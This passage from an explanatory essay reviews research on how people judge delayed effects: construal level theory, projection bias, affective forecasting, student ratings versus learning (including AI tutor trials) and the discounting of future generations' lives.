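Distance in time therefore probably has some effect on how abstractly people think, at least when they stop to imagine the date. The better estimates range from about 0.1 to 0.3, with the lower end applying to people who only read "next year" in a question, as raters usually would. Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, argues against treating the replication as a simple pass or fail for the theory. But the original claim was that distance has a broad and basic influence on thought, and an effect this small gives that claim little support.

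### Choices between desirable and feasible options

The replication tested how people describe activities. The prediction that desirability outweighs feasibility in choices about the distant future matters more for judgements about delayed consequences, and the replication did not test it.

The evidence for it begins with a study in the same 1998 paper, in which Liberman and Trope had students choose between real academic assignments that differed in interest and difficulty. Interest had relatively more influence on choices for the distant future, and difficulty on choices for the near future. But the students may have had good reasons for this, since they would have known how busy they were going to be next week but not later in the term. Present bias could also contribute, because a difficult assignment requires effort straight away and some of its benefits may come later.

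Trope and Liberman describe later experiments that avoid the second problem. In one, people considered two radios, one with good sound and a poor clock, the other with poor sound and a good clock. A buyer gets the sound and the clock at the same time, so present bias should not favour either. People still preferred good sound more strongly when the purchase was further in the future.

In another experiment, people chose between a funny film that taught them little and an informative film that wasn't funny. Greater distance in time increased the preference for the informative film when the goal was to learn, and for the funny film when the goal was to get into a good mood. Distance thus gave more weight to whichever quality served the goal, which counts against the idea that people simply become more serious about the distant future.

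These experiments are well designed to separate the theory from its rivals, but their results, if real, now need another explanation. Suppose distance raises abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations. Even if each standard deviation of abstraction shifted preferences by a full standard deviation, which would be a very strong influence, distance would shift preferences by only 0.08 standard deviations through abstraction. Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small effect on abstraction could produce the large effects on behaviour in the literature. Either the published effects on behaviour are also too large, or something other than abstraction causes them.

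There is some evidence that the published effects are too large. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 randomly selected studies from the literature, with 6,513 participants in total. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.2. In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić (2014) also found no systematic effect of temporal distance on how harshly people judge wrongdoing or how highly they rate good deeds, but did find an effect of social distance.

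Neither result settles whether students choosing a distant assignment care less about its difficulty. For the 1998 paper, *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future decisions*, FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only the 2026 replication, so it records no replication of the paper's studies of choice. The patient who prefers the exercise class when it is a year away is therefore a plausible case, but the psychological explanation for that preference is weak.

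### Past and future

The evidence suggests that an event a year ago does not seem as abstract as one a year from now, although construal level theory predicts that the two should seem equally abstract. In *Association between abstraction level and time*, Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023) had people sort words by pressing keys. People responded faster when words about the future shared a key with abstract nouns and words about the present shared one with concrete nouns. This pattern largely disappeared when words about the past replaced those about the future.

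People may also value past and future events differently, even when they are equally far away. In *A Wrinkle in Time* (2008), Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked people to imagine five hours of data entry and name a fair payment for it. Those who imagined doing the work a month from now asked for about $125 on average, while those who imagined having done it a month ago asked for about $62. If people discounted by distance alone, the two figures would be the same. Thinking about future events aroused stronger feelings than thinking about past ones, which may explain the difference.

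The asymmetry disappeared when the same people valued both a past and a future event. This suggests that they did not consider the asymmetry reasonable, although they may just have wanted to appear consistent.

If people value aches the way they value data entry, a patient would put a higher price on avoiding a year of aching joints before it began than on the same year once it was over. The patient could then give the aches less weight in hindsight despite knowing exactly how bad they were, so the difference between the two judgements would not be a correction of a forecast error.

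The direction of the asymmetry seems to vary between cultures. In 2012, Tieyuan Guo and colleagues found that European Canadians also valued a future event more than an identical past one, but Chinese participants valued the past event more.

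## How well do people foresee the delayed effects they judge?

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, even a patient who does not discount can choose the wrong drug, because they have poor information about the future. But people also make predictable mistakes about things they know well, such as how hungry they will be after lunch.

### Projecting today's tastes onto the future

How much people enjoy or mind something depends on the state they are in when it happens, for example whether they are hungry or have had time to get used to it. People usually know in which direction their tastes will change, but they underestimate how far. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this *projection bias* and describe it with a formula:

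ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′)

Here c is the future experience, s is the state the person will be in when it happens, and s′ is their state now. The experience will be worth u(c, s) to them when it happens, and would be worth u(c, s′) to them in their current state. Their prediction, ũ, is a mixture of these two values. If α is 0, they predict correctly, and if α is 1, they assume that their tastes will not change.

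Suppose the patient with back pain hardly leaves the house now, so aching joints would reduce their comfort by only 2 points. In a year, with a better back, they will want to walk every day, and the same ache will reduce their comfort by 8 points. With α = 0.5, they predict a loss of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 points. They therefore value drug A at 10 − 5 = 5 and drug B at 4, and choose A, although A is really worth only 2. With these numbers, they make the wrong choice whenever α is above one third.

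Projection bias can also make a delayed harm look too large. If the ache subtracts 8 points at first but only 3 once the patient is used to it, a patient with α = 0.5 will expect it to keep subtracting 5.5. To predict whether a person will worry too little or too much about a delayed effect, we therefore need to know how their tastes will change.

In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested people's predictions about hunger. They asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later, either late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, or just after lunch. The options included apples, bananas, crisps and chocolate bars. Some workers were hungry when they chose, and others had just eaten. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

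| | Snack due in the late afternoon | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

The workers allowed for their future hunger, since more of them chose unhealthy snacks for the late afternoon. But their hunger when choosing also affected their choices, although it would be long gone when the snack arrived. The 78 and 26 percent come from workers whose hunger would be the same on both occasions, so we can treat these figures as their true tastes. Hungry workers choosing for after lunch should then have chosen unhealthy snacks 26 percent of the time. They did so 42 percent of the time, which is about three tenths of the way from 26 to 78. Workers who had just eaten and were choosing for the late afternoon erred by about four tenths of the same gap in the other direction. These errors suggest an α of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, although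 percentages of people are only a crude substitute for the utilities in the formula.

Projection bias can make people abandon their plans even if they have no present bias. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a stressed student who underestimates how addictive cigarettes are, starts smoking intending to quit after graduation, and then carries on. The bias can also lead people to buy too much. Someone considering a kayak may overestimate how often they will want to use it if the day is sunny, and underestimate it if the day is wet. This can lead to too many purchases because someone who wrongly decides not to buy can come back another day, while a purchase is usually harder to undo.

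### Predicting for other people

Raters who judge on behalf of others seem to make a similar mistake. Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and Loewenstein gave coffee mugs to some participants, who asked an average of $6.37 to sell them. Participants without a mug would pay only $1.85. When the researchers offered rewards for accurate guesses, owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Both groups realised that the others would value the mug differently but underestimated the difference by almost half.

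The consequences are more serious in medicine. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, people who were not patients predicted that life on long-term dialysis would have a quality of 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. If we simply multiply quality by years, ten years on dialysis are worth 3.9 healthy years to non-patients and 5.6 to patients, so non-patients would prefer five years in perfect health, while patients would prefer the ten on dialysis.

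Loewenstein and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Baron and others in which more precise scales widened the gap between patients' and non-patients' answers. This counts against the explanation that patients use the scale differently because they have become accustomed to poor health. Peter Ubel and colleagues also found that non-patients gave answers closer to those of patients after thinking carefully about how people adapt, which suggests that they had underestimated adaptation, at least in part.

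### Predicting feelings

Psychologists call predictions about one's own emotions *affective forecasts*. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert divide them into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) reports that people predict very accurately whether a feeling will be good or bad. However, many studies have found that people overestimate the strength and duration of their feelings, a tendency researchers call the *impact bias*.

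Christopher Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life in a year, with and without a transplant. A year later, those who had received a kidney reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, while those without a transplant reported a higher one. Because the same people made the predictions and the later reports, differences between patients and healthy people cannot explain the result.

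One explanation is that people underestimate how much they will adapt. Another is that they focus on the event and forget the rest of their lives. Ubel and colleagues tested the second explanation by prompting non-patients to think more broadly about life with an illness. If too narrow a focus were the problem, their estimates of patients' quality of life should have risen, but they fell. This result favours the first explanation for these medical predictions. However, people don't always underestimate adaptation. In some studies, people expected to get used to noise but became more irritated by it.

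Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask about it. Forecasting studies often ask people how they will feel in general after an event, but participants may think the question is about their feelings towards the event. When they later report their general feelings, they may be thinking about something else, so the forecast looks exaggerated. In a meta-analysis and several experiments, Levine and colleagues found that people predicted the strength of their feelings more accurately when the question was about the event itself.

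Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the meta-analysis had left out many studies that contradicted it, classified studies badly, miscoded some, and combined experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine and colleagues repeated the analysis with the suggested exclusions and corrections, and report in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same. The disagreement is mainly about how strong people's feelings are at first. Even Levine and colleagues accept that people may overestimate how long their feelings will last.

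The criticism affects what we should conclude about people's foresight, but people can still choose badly. Suppose that the ache lowers the patient's comfort by 12 points while they notice it, and that they notice it two thirds of the time. On average, it then lowers their comfort by 8 points. A patient who predicts 12 is right about how bad the ache will feel when they notice it. But if they use that figure to choose between the drugs, they will value drug A at −2 instead of 2. To choose well, people need to predict their general level of comfort, which they do less accurately.

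The impact bias also counteracts impatience. If the patient expects to lose 12 points to the ache and gives next year two thirds of the weight of today, the ache counts for 8 points and the patient chooses drug B, as they would with a correct forecast and no discounting. A patient may therefore choose well because two errors offset each other, and correcting only one could make the choice worse. But the impact bias can only exaggerate an effect that the patient has thought of. If nobody mentions the ache, the patient will probably leave it out.

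The literature may understate people's foresight. Doré and colleagues (2016), who used a ten-year study of people's feelings about the September 11 attacks, note that psychologists have studied what makes forecasts inaccurate far more than what makes them accurate.

### Feeling of learning and test scores

Studies of feelings have to compare one self-report with another, and the later report may also be wrong. Education allows a firmer check, because researchers can compare how much students think they have learned with how well they then do on a test.

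*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching physics at Harvard. In active learning, students tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. In the passive lecture, the instructor explained the same problems while students listened and filled in the answers. Both used the same slides and handouts. The researchers randomly divided students into two groups for two consecutive classes in the twelfth week of term. One group had active learning for the first class, on static equilibrium, and a lecture for the second, on fluids. The other group had the lecture first and active learning second.

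After each class, 149 students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", and then answered 12 multiple-choice questions. Someone who had not seen the teaching materials wrote the questions. Students' ratings of how much they had learned were 0.56 standard deviations lower after active learning than after the lecture, but their test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher. They also wanted all their physics classes taught like the lecture more than they wanted them taught like the active class.

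In later interviews with 17 of the students, 15 said that the active class lacked flow, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for learning, and took their own struggle with the problems as a sign that they weren't learning. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt that they had learned more, and once the researchers controlled for these ratings, the teaching method made no further difference to how much students felt they had learned. The similarity between the statements "the instructor was effective" and "I learned a great deal" weakens this evidence. However, students in further interviews said that they understood "effective" mainly as clear, organised and smooth.

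The Psychonomic Society's *Avoiding illusions of learning* describes an experiment by Northern and colleagues in which students watched either a fluent or a disfluent lecture with the same content. Those who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more, but their notes and test scores were no better.

The Harvard students took the test directly after rating the class, so their ratings missed a difference in learning that already existed. The study does not show how much either group remembered a month later. In ordinary courses, too, students in classes with more group work seem to feel they learn less. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. But students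 were not assigned to classes at random, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

### Ratings and later courses

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) followed students for longer, using records of 10,534 who attended the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigns students to professors at random in its compulsory courses, so good students cannot seek out particular professors. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and takes the same exams. Each professor marks one exam question for all students, so a lenient professor cannot favour their own. All students must then take further courses that build on calculus, including several in engineering.

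Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's *value added*, meaning how much better or worse the professor's students did than other students with similar backgrounds. They estimated this separately for the calculus course and for the later courses, and compared both estimates with the professor's average student ratings.

Professors with higher student ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus (r = 0.36) but worse in later courses (r = −0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for calculus results. Senior professors' students tended to do worse in calculus but better in later courses.

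Unlike the Harvard students' ratings, these ratings correlated with better results on the immediate exam, but that exam was a poor guide to later learning. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may stick closely to the exam material, while more experienced ones teach a broader understanding that helps in engineering. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so they could have taught to the test, but the researchers did not observe their teaching.

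The reversal is less certain than the correlations suggest. The rank correlation between professors' effects on calculus and on later courses is −0.68, but the underlying statistical model implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which is not distinguishable from zero. The negative link between ratings and later results was more consistent. It appeared for all six rating questions, although for three it was significant only at the 10 percent level. The effect on any one student was also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average at preparing students for later courses raised their later results by about 0.05 standard deviations.

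### When immediate impressions are right

An immediate impression leads to the right choice if the option that makes the better impression also has better later effects, or if the later effects are too small to change the ranking. This often happens, even in education.

*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment much like the one at Harvard, with 146 second-year medical students and almost the same rating questions. Test scores were 0.27 standard deviations higher after active learning than after a lecture, and students' feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher. The effect on feeling of learning was the same size as at Harvard but in the opposite direction.

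The active sessions may have been less of a struggle for the medical students than for the Harvard students. The medical students had one or two minutes to discuss each multiple-choice question and then got a short explanation, whereas the Harvard students worked on difficult problems that they did not at first know how to solve. The medical students had also done team-based learning in their first year. If this explains why the results differed, impressions mislead when the better option feels harder, not whenever students have to take part.

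Students may also be right to prefer a lecture. *Comparing active teaching to hybrid lecture-based method for learning radiology basics* reports that students rated a course that included lectures 9.4 out of 10 for satisfaction, compared with 8.0 for a fully active one. Those in the course with lectures also improved more, both immediately and on a later test. The study took place at a single centre, but it included a delayed test, which the Harvard and medical school experiments did not.

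Knowledge of the subject seems to help. In the Harvard experiment, students who already knew more physics judged their own learning more accurately, though the statistical evidence for this was modest. Experience with a teaching method may help too. Deslauriers told the *Harvard Gazette* that overall course evaluations had risen in every Harvard course his group converted to active learning. In one course, the instructor began with a 20-minute talk about why lectures can feel more instructive than they are. By the end of the semester, over 65 percent of students said they felt significantly better about the effectiveness of active learning. There was no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds without the talk.

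Students can also get better evidence of what they have learned than how smoothly the lesson went. *Improving Metacognition in the Classroom* recommends that they wait before judging their learning, try to produce answers from memory, and then check them.

### AI tutors

An AI tutor can make practice easier without making students better at the subject. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Students with access did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse than the others in an exam without help. Anyone who judged the two methods by the practice sessions would have picked the one that led to worse exam results. In three experiments by Liu and colleagues, AI help improved people's performance in mathematics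 and reading, but they persisted less and did worse on later tasks without it.

Students' ratings of feedback may not reflect its delayed effects on learning. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) examined which features of an AI tutor's feedback were associated with high helpfulness ratings from students. How students engaged with the feedback predicted their ratings much better than the quality of the teaching did. Students liked feedback that guided them to the next step, and were less happy with feedback that only pointed out a mistake. Being told the next step may help some students learn, but it may spare others effort they would have learned from. The ratings don't show which happened, and the study did not measure learning.

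With other designs, students both like AI tutors and learn from them. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared college students who used an AI tutor with students in an active-learning class. Those with the tutor learned more than twice as much in less time and felt more engaged. Kestin and Miller had also worked on the 2019 Harvard study, in which students' feelings did not match their test scores.

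Few trials of AI tutors have measured both how much students like the tutor and how well they do later. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms that measured whether students could answer the first question of the next unit. Of the students helped by LearnLM, an AI tutor supervised by a human, 66.2 percent succeeded, compared with 60.7 percent of those helped by a human tutor alone. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the AI tutor may have had no advantage. Only 27 students answered the survey about their experience, too few to show whether the students who liked the tutor most also learned most.

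The largest of these trials, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), also collected pairwise judgements, though from experts. It tested 2,383 students before and after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, using newly written tests in the style of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and about as much as those with human tutors. In a separate study, 51 experienced human tutors made 2,028 comparisons between lesson plans that different AI models had written for the same student.

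The experts' preferences partly matched what students experienced. Fewer students disputed the answers of AI tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred, with a rank correlation of 0.71 for mathematics. But the experts tended to prefer the lesson plans of Anthropic's models, while among the strongest quarter of mathematics students, four of the five AI tutors with the highest average gains were versions of Google's Gemini. This second comparison is exploratory and covers only some of the students, so it is weak evidence that the experts were wrong.

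Faster replies from AI tutors make a session more pleasant, and they also went with better results in mathematics. Students sent more messages to tutors that replied faster, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems improved more. These are only correlations, and improvement was measured right after the hour of tutoring. At the Air Force Academy, the professors whose students did best in the first exam were not the ones who best prepared their students for later courses.

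## Do people value effects on future generations less?

The patient who chooses drug A will live with the aching joints, but other decisions, such as how to store nuclear waste, mainly affect people who are not yet born. A rater comparing options for such a decision will not experience the later effects, so impatience and weak self-control cannot explain why the rater might give those effects little weight.

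In *Valuing future life and future lives*, Frederick (2006) applies the distinction between time discounting and time preference to other people's futures. A rater can choose earlier welfare over later welfare for various reasons, but the choice is a judgement about the worth of future people only if the rater prefers the earlier welfare simply because it comes earlier.

### Lives now and lives later

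The best-known evidence comes from *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994), which analysed telephone surveys of about 2,600 American households from 1990 and 1991. In the basic version, interviewers said that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. They asked respondents to choose between a government programme that would save the 100 and one that would save the 200, explaining that the two cost the same and there was money for only one. After each answer, the interviewer usually changed the number of future lives to make the rejected programme more attractive, and asked again.

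*Discounting Human Lives*, a summary for general readers from Resources for the Future, reports that 68 percent of respondents chose to save 100 lives now rather than 200 in 25 years. Many would not switch at any number the interviewers offered. Thirty-eight percent still preferred saving 100 people now to saving 4,000 in 25 years, and 47 percent preferred saving 100 now to saving 7,000 in a century. About 10 percent chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

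The table shows how many future lives the median respondent considered as good as one life today, and the yearly discount rate this implies with continuous compounding.

| Years until the lives are saved | Future lives equal to one today | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 44 | 3.8% |

The discount rate falls as the delay grows, as it does for money. A life loses more than half its weight in the first five years, but this steep early decline has little to do with future generations, because nearly everyone whom a programme could save in that time is already alive. If less concern for people not yet born were the only cause, the weight should stay close to 1 at first. Between 50 and 100 years, the number of future lives judged equal to saving one today quadruples, which corresponds to a discount rate of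 about 2.8 percent a year. This later decline could reflect less concern for later generations, although the 50-year and 100-year figures come from different samples.

Self-interest seems to explain some of the answers. Older people discounted future lives more, and so did people with children at home when the delay was 25 years or longer. Parents may have wanted to protect their children while the children were young. However, the 40 percent of the national sample who said they had considered the effects on themselves or their families were not significantly more likely to choose the present.

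The national sample also chose between $10,000 now and a larger sum in five or ten years. The discount rates for money, about 20 and 10 percent, were close to those for lives. People who always took the money now also discounted lives more heavily. This might reflect a general preference for the present, or people may just answer similar questions in similar ways. People who answered the questions about lives first had discount rates for lives about 20 percent lower than those who had just answered the questions about money.

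### Why the answers are hard to read as a moral view

Interviewers in the Washington area asked people who always chose to save lives now why they did so. Thirty-one percent said that technological progress would make it possible to save people in the future, and 15 percent said that the future was uncertain. Another 32 percent said that one should live day by day, which may mean that they cared less about the future or just that they saw today's problems as more urgent.

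Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that respondents who relied on technology may not have answered the intended question. Suppose a respondent values all lives equally but thinks there is a 90 percent chance that new technology will save the future victims anyway. A programme would have to offer to save 1,000 lives in 25 years to match one that saves 100 now. A researcher would record a discount rate of about 9 percent, which is above the median, even though the respondent does not discount lives at all. Sunstein and Rowell (2007) make the same distinction for regulators, who should allow for new technology when they project future harms but should not confuse this with discounting.

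In 2003, Shane Frederick tested how much the result depends on how the question is asked. He gave 401 people surveys about saving lives now or later, using seven question formats. Some people chose between programmes, for example, while others filled in the number of lives that would make two programmes equally good. Filling in a number produced lower discount rates than choosing, and in many of the formats people showed no preference for the current generation over future ones.

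*Discounting* (2011), a blog post that quotes the study at length, gives Frederick's explanation. Different questions bring different considerations to mind, such as uncertainty, efficiency or fairness between generations, and they also contain cues about what a reasonable answer would be. Someone offered a choice between saving 100 lives now and 200 later may assume the dates should matter, because otherwise there would be little reason to ask. Frederick and Daniel Read found an even larger effect with money. When people named the sum in 30 years that would be as good as $100 today, the median was $10,000, which values a future dollar at one cent. The median was $50, or 50 cents per future dollar, when people instead named the sum today that would be as good as $100 in 30 years.

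Twenty-nine of Frederick's respondents wrote comments to justify their choices, and none said they cared less about future people. Many doubted that the deaths would happen, and others did not trust the government to keep a programme going for so long. These comments are weak evidence, since only a few people volunteered them and others may have been reluctant to admit to caring less. We also cannot assume that people revealed their real views in the question formats where they treated generations equally. A question that draws attention to fairness may encourage people to say that all lives count equally, just as a choice between dates encourages them to discount future lives.

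The figure of 44 lives therefore reflects a forecast about technology and government, some self-interest, the question format and perhaps a moral view. To isolate the moral view, a survey would have to convince respondents that the future deaths are certain without a programme and that the programme is certain to work. Even then, respondents' moral convictions about the worth of future people should not depend on whether the survey has them choose an option or fill in a blank.

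Other surveys have found more concern for the future. *Do people favour policies that protect future generations* reports a representative British survey of nearly 10,000 people, who chose between three policies with different benefits for their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Only a minority chose the policy that most benefited their own generation, whether the aim was to save lives or to prevent flood damage. But these generations include people's own families, so the result may be weak evidence of how much they care about strangers centuries away.

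Revesz and Shahabian (2011), in *Climate Change and Future Generations*, describe a Swedish study with much longer delays. People judged how serious it would be if nuclear fuel leaked from storage between 10,000 and one million years from now. Almost a third did not discount later leaks at all, and the average rate among the others was practically zero. However, even a tiny yearly rate can produce a large difference over such long periods. Someone who considers a leak in a million years only a tenth as serious as one in 10,000 years has a discount rate of about 0.0002 percent a year.

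### The dispute over temporal neutrality

Philosophers and economists also disagree about how much weight people *should* give to future generations. *Pure time preference* between generations means giving less weight to people's welfare only because they live later. *Temporal neutrality* is the view that this is wrong. The table shows how many lives at a later date would count as much as one life today at three rates of pure time preference.

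| Rate a year | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 |
| 3% | 19.2 | 2.6 million |

At an annual discount rate of 1 percent, a life in 100 years counts as 0.37 of a life today, and at 3 percent it counts as 0.05. A government that has to choose between saving 10 people now and 100 people in a century would save the later group at the lower rate, because the 100 would count as 37, and the present group at the higher rate, because the 100 would count as about 5.

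The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in 1874 that the time at which a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. He accepted that we are less certain how our actions will affect later people, but not that those people matter less. He assumed that we should make moral judgements from a point of view that is nobody's in particular. From that point of view, the present has no special status, because every date is the present to the people alive at the time. Someone who thinks morality lets people favour those close to them can reject this assumption.

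In his 1928 work on how much a nation should save, Frank Ramsey called discounting later welfare "ethically indefensible" and said it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The second claim is about psychology, and it supports the first only if we should disregard preferences that we know come from a failure to imagine something. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) provides some evidence for the psychological claim. In its four experiments, with 4,698 participants, people felt less empathy for another person's suffering if it was in the future. But people can feel less empathy for suffering without judging that it matters less. Many people feel little about a distant earthquake and still think that its victims count as much as their neighbours.

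Derek Parfit argued, partly in work with the economist Tyler Cowen, that the good reasons for discounting future effects concern things that often come with delay, rather than delay itself. Distant predictions are more often false, for example, and later generations may be richer. He thought we should allow for each reason directly, because a discount rate would also reduce the weight of a distant harm that is certain to happen to poor people. He compared time with space, where distant effects are also harder to predict but nobody would count a death for 1 percent less with every mile. The argument assumes that no reason to discount remains after we have allowed for all the others.

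Defenders of special concern for people nearer in time think it is justified because people have stronger ties to those closer to them. Parents may put their own children before strangers, and the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1999 that a generation may likewise give its own welfare extra weight. This defence assumes that partiality is legitimate and that it extends from families to whole generations.

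Even if both are true, they do not justify a constant yearly discount rate. If each generation may favour itself over all later ones, the weight on later generations should drop once and then stay level, as with the β in Phelps and Pollak's model. At 3 percent a year, someone living in 200 years counts for a nineteenth as much as someone living in 100, although people alive today know neither of them. Ties also depend more on relationships than on dates, so the same argument would allow a country to discount foreigners who are alive now. Parfit accepted that people may owe more to their own children than to remote descendants, but he did not accept that this concern should shrink towards nothing or excuse inflicting serious harm.

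Philosophers have also defended discounting one's own future. *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, Frederick's dissertation, describes the view that no single self persists through a life, so neglecting oneself in 30 years is like neglecting somebody else. This argument doesn't help justify discounting between generations, because everyone already agrees that future generations are different people, and the dispute is about whether they may count for less.

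### The social discount rate

Governments use a *social discount rate* to compare the costs and benefits of a policy at different dates. The usual formula for it comes from Ramsey's work:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, ρ is the rate of pure time preference, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. η measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Someone who is neutral between generations (ρ = 0) can therefore still discount future money because they expect later people to be richer.

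Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government set ρ at 0.1 percent to allow for the chance that humanity dies out (Carson and Roth Tran, 2009, *Discounting Behavior and Environmental Decisions*). With η = 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, this gave a social discount rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus used a ρ of 3 percent in much of his work on climate change, which would give a rate of 4.3 percent with Stern's other figures. Preventing $100 of damage in a century would then be worth about $1.50 today, compared with about $25 at Stern's rate. Stern recommended immediate, aggressive action, while Nordhaus favoured starting slowly, and much of the difference came from the discount rate.

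A ρ close to zero can mean that people alive today have to save a great deal. Suppose that savings always earn a return of r = 4 percent a year. According to Ramsey's formula, consumption on the best path grows at the rate g = (r − ρ)/η. Wealth has to grow at the same rate, so people must save a share g/r of their income. With Stern's values of ρ and η, that share is 97.5 percent. Critics conclude that neutrality would keep each generation close to subsistence for the benefit of the next.

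Raising ρ to 3 percent lowers the share to 25 percent, but raising η to 2 while keeping ρ at 0.1 percent also lowers it, to about 49 percent. A higher η gives more weight to poorer people, who in a growing economy are the earlier generations. The objection therefore depends on the further premise that we should limit sacrifice by counting later people for less. We could instead care more about inequality or directly limit what any generation must give up.

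Economists also disagree about where ρ should come from. In 1996, Arrow and colleagues distinguished between a *prescriptive* approach, which takes it from ethics, and a *descriptive* one, which takes it from people's choices. The descriptive approach assumes that the preferences of people alive today should decide what they owe to people who cannot vote or trade with them. Revesz and Shahabian object that the choices it relies on, such as how much to save, mostly reflect how people weigh their own futures. People may also be willing to pay for a cleaner climate if everyone else does, but not alone. Surveys about saving lives avoid both problems, but Frederick's results make it hard to know which answer a government should use.

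In 1991, an American court overturned a ban on many asbestos products partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had discounted the ban's costs but not the lives it would save. Sunstein and Rowell argue that regulators who discount in such cases are discounting money, not lives. If workers accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for an extra $600, regulators value preventing one expected death at $6 million. They then discount the $6 million like any other sum that could earn interest.

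The return on invested money can justify delaying a rescue without treating later lives as less valuable. If $1 million saves one person today, that sum invested at 3 percent for a century could save 19 people, if the cost of saving a life stays the same. But future people benefit only if someone invests the money for them and the harm can still be prevented by then. Sunstein and Rowell accept that discounting can lead one generation to impose heavy burdens on another, and treat fairness between generations as a separate question.

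The choice of discount rate still has large effects on policy. According to the Cato Institute, the official American estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon emissions fell to $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term and rose to $190 under Joe Biden, and much of this change came from different discount rates.

Experts agree more about the overall discount rate, r, than about the reasons for it. In 2018, Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of about 200 experts on social discounting. The median recommendation for r was 2 percent, and more than three quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. For ρ, the rate of pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the average was 1.1 percent. At the median ρ, a life in 100 years has 61 percent of the weight of a life today, compared with about 2 percent in the American surveys. The two figures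 are not directly comparable, because the experts gave a rate for pure time preference alone, while the public's answers also reflected doubts about whether the deaths would happen. In 2023, Frikk Nesje, Drupp and colleagues extended the comparison to philosophers and found that they supported similar climate policies to economists, but for different reasons.

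## Does evidence about delayed effects correct the judgement?

A patient may wrongly prefer drug A for any of three reasons. They may not know that the drug makes the joints ache after a year. They may know this, and even have a chart of how other patients felt each month, but have no overall total and be unable to work one out. Or they may have the facts and the total but still think mainly about this week's relief. A leaflet about side effects would help in the first case but not in the other two.

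### A total for the whole term

American presidential elections depend far more on the economy in the election year than on the three years before it. Voters show this bias even though their task seems easier than the patient's, since the years they are judging are over and the figures are public. The emphasis on the election year makes the results partly a matter of luck, because a recession can come in any year. It also rewards presidents who stimulate the economy just before the vote and leave the inflation until afterwards.

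Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, asked voters how they judge a president's economic performance. Voters said they gave all four years about equal weight, with only a little extra for recent ones. The researchers then showed people graphs of the economy in each year of a term, without naming the president, and asked them to rate it. People rated Bill Clinton's first term much more highly than Jimmy Carter's term, although total growth was higher under Carter. Across more than two dozen of their studies like this, the fourth year consistently dominated the ratings. When Healy and Lenz told people the total growth over the term, the extra emphasis on the final year disappeared.

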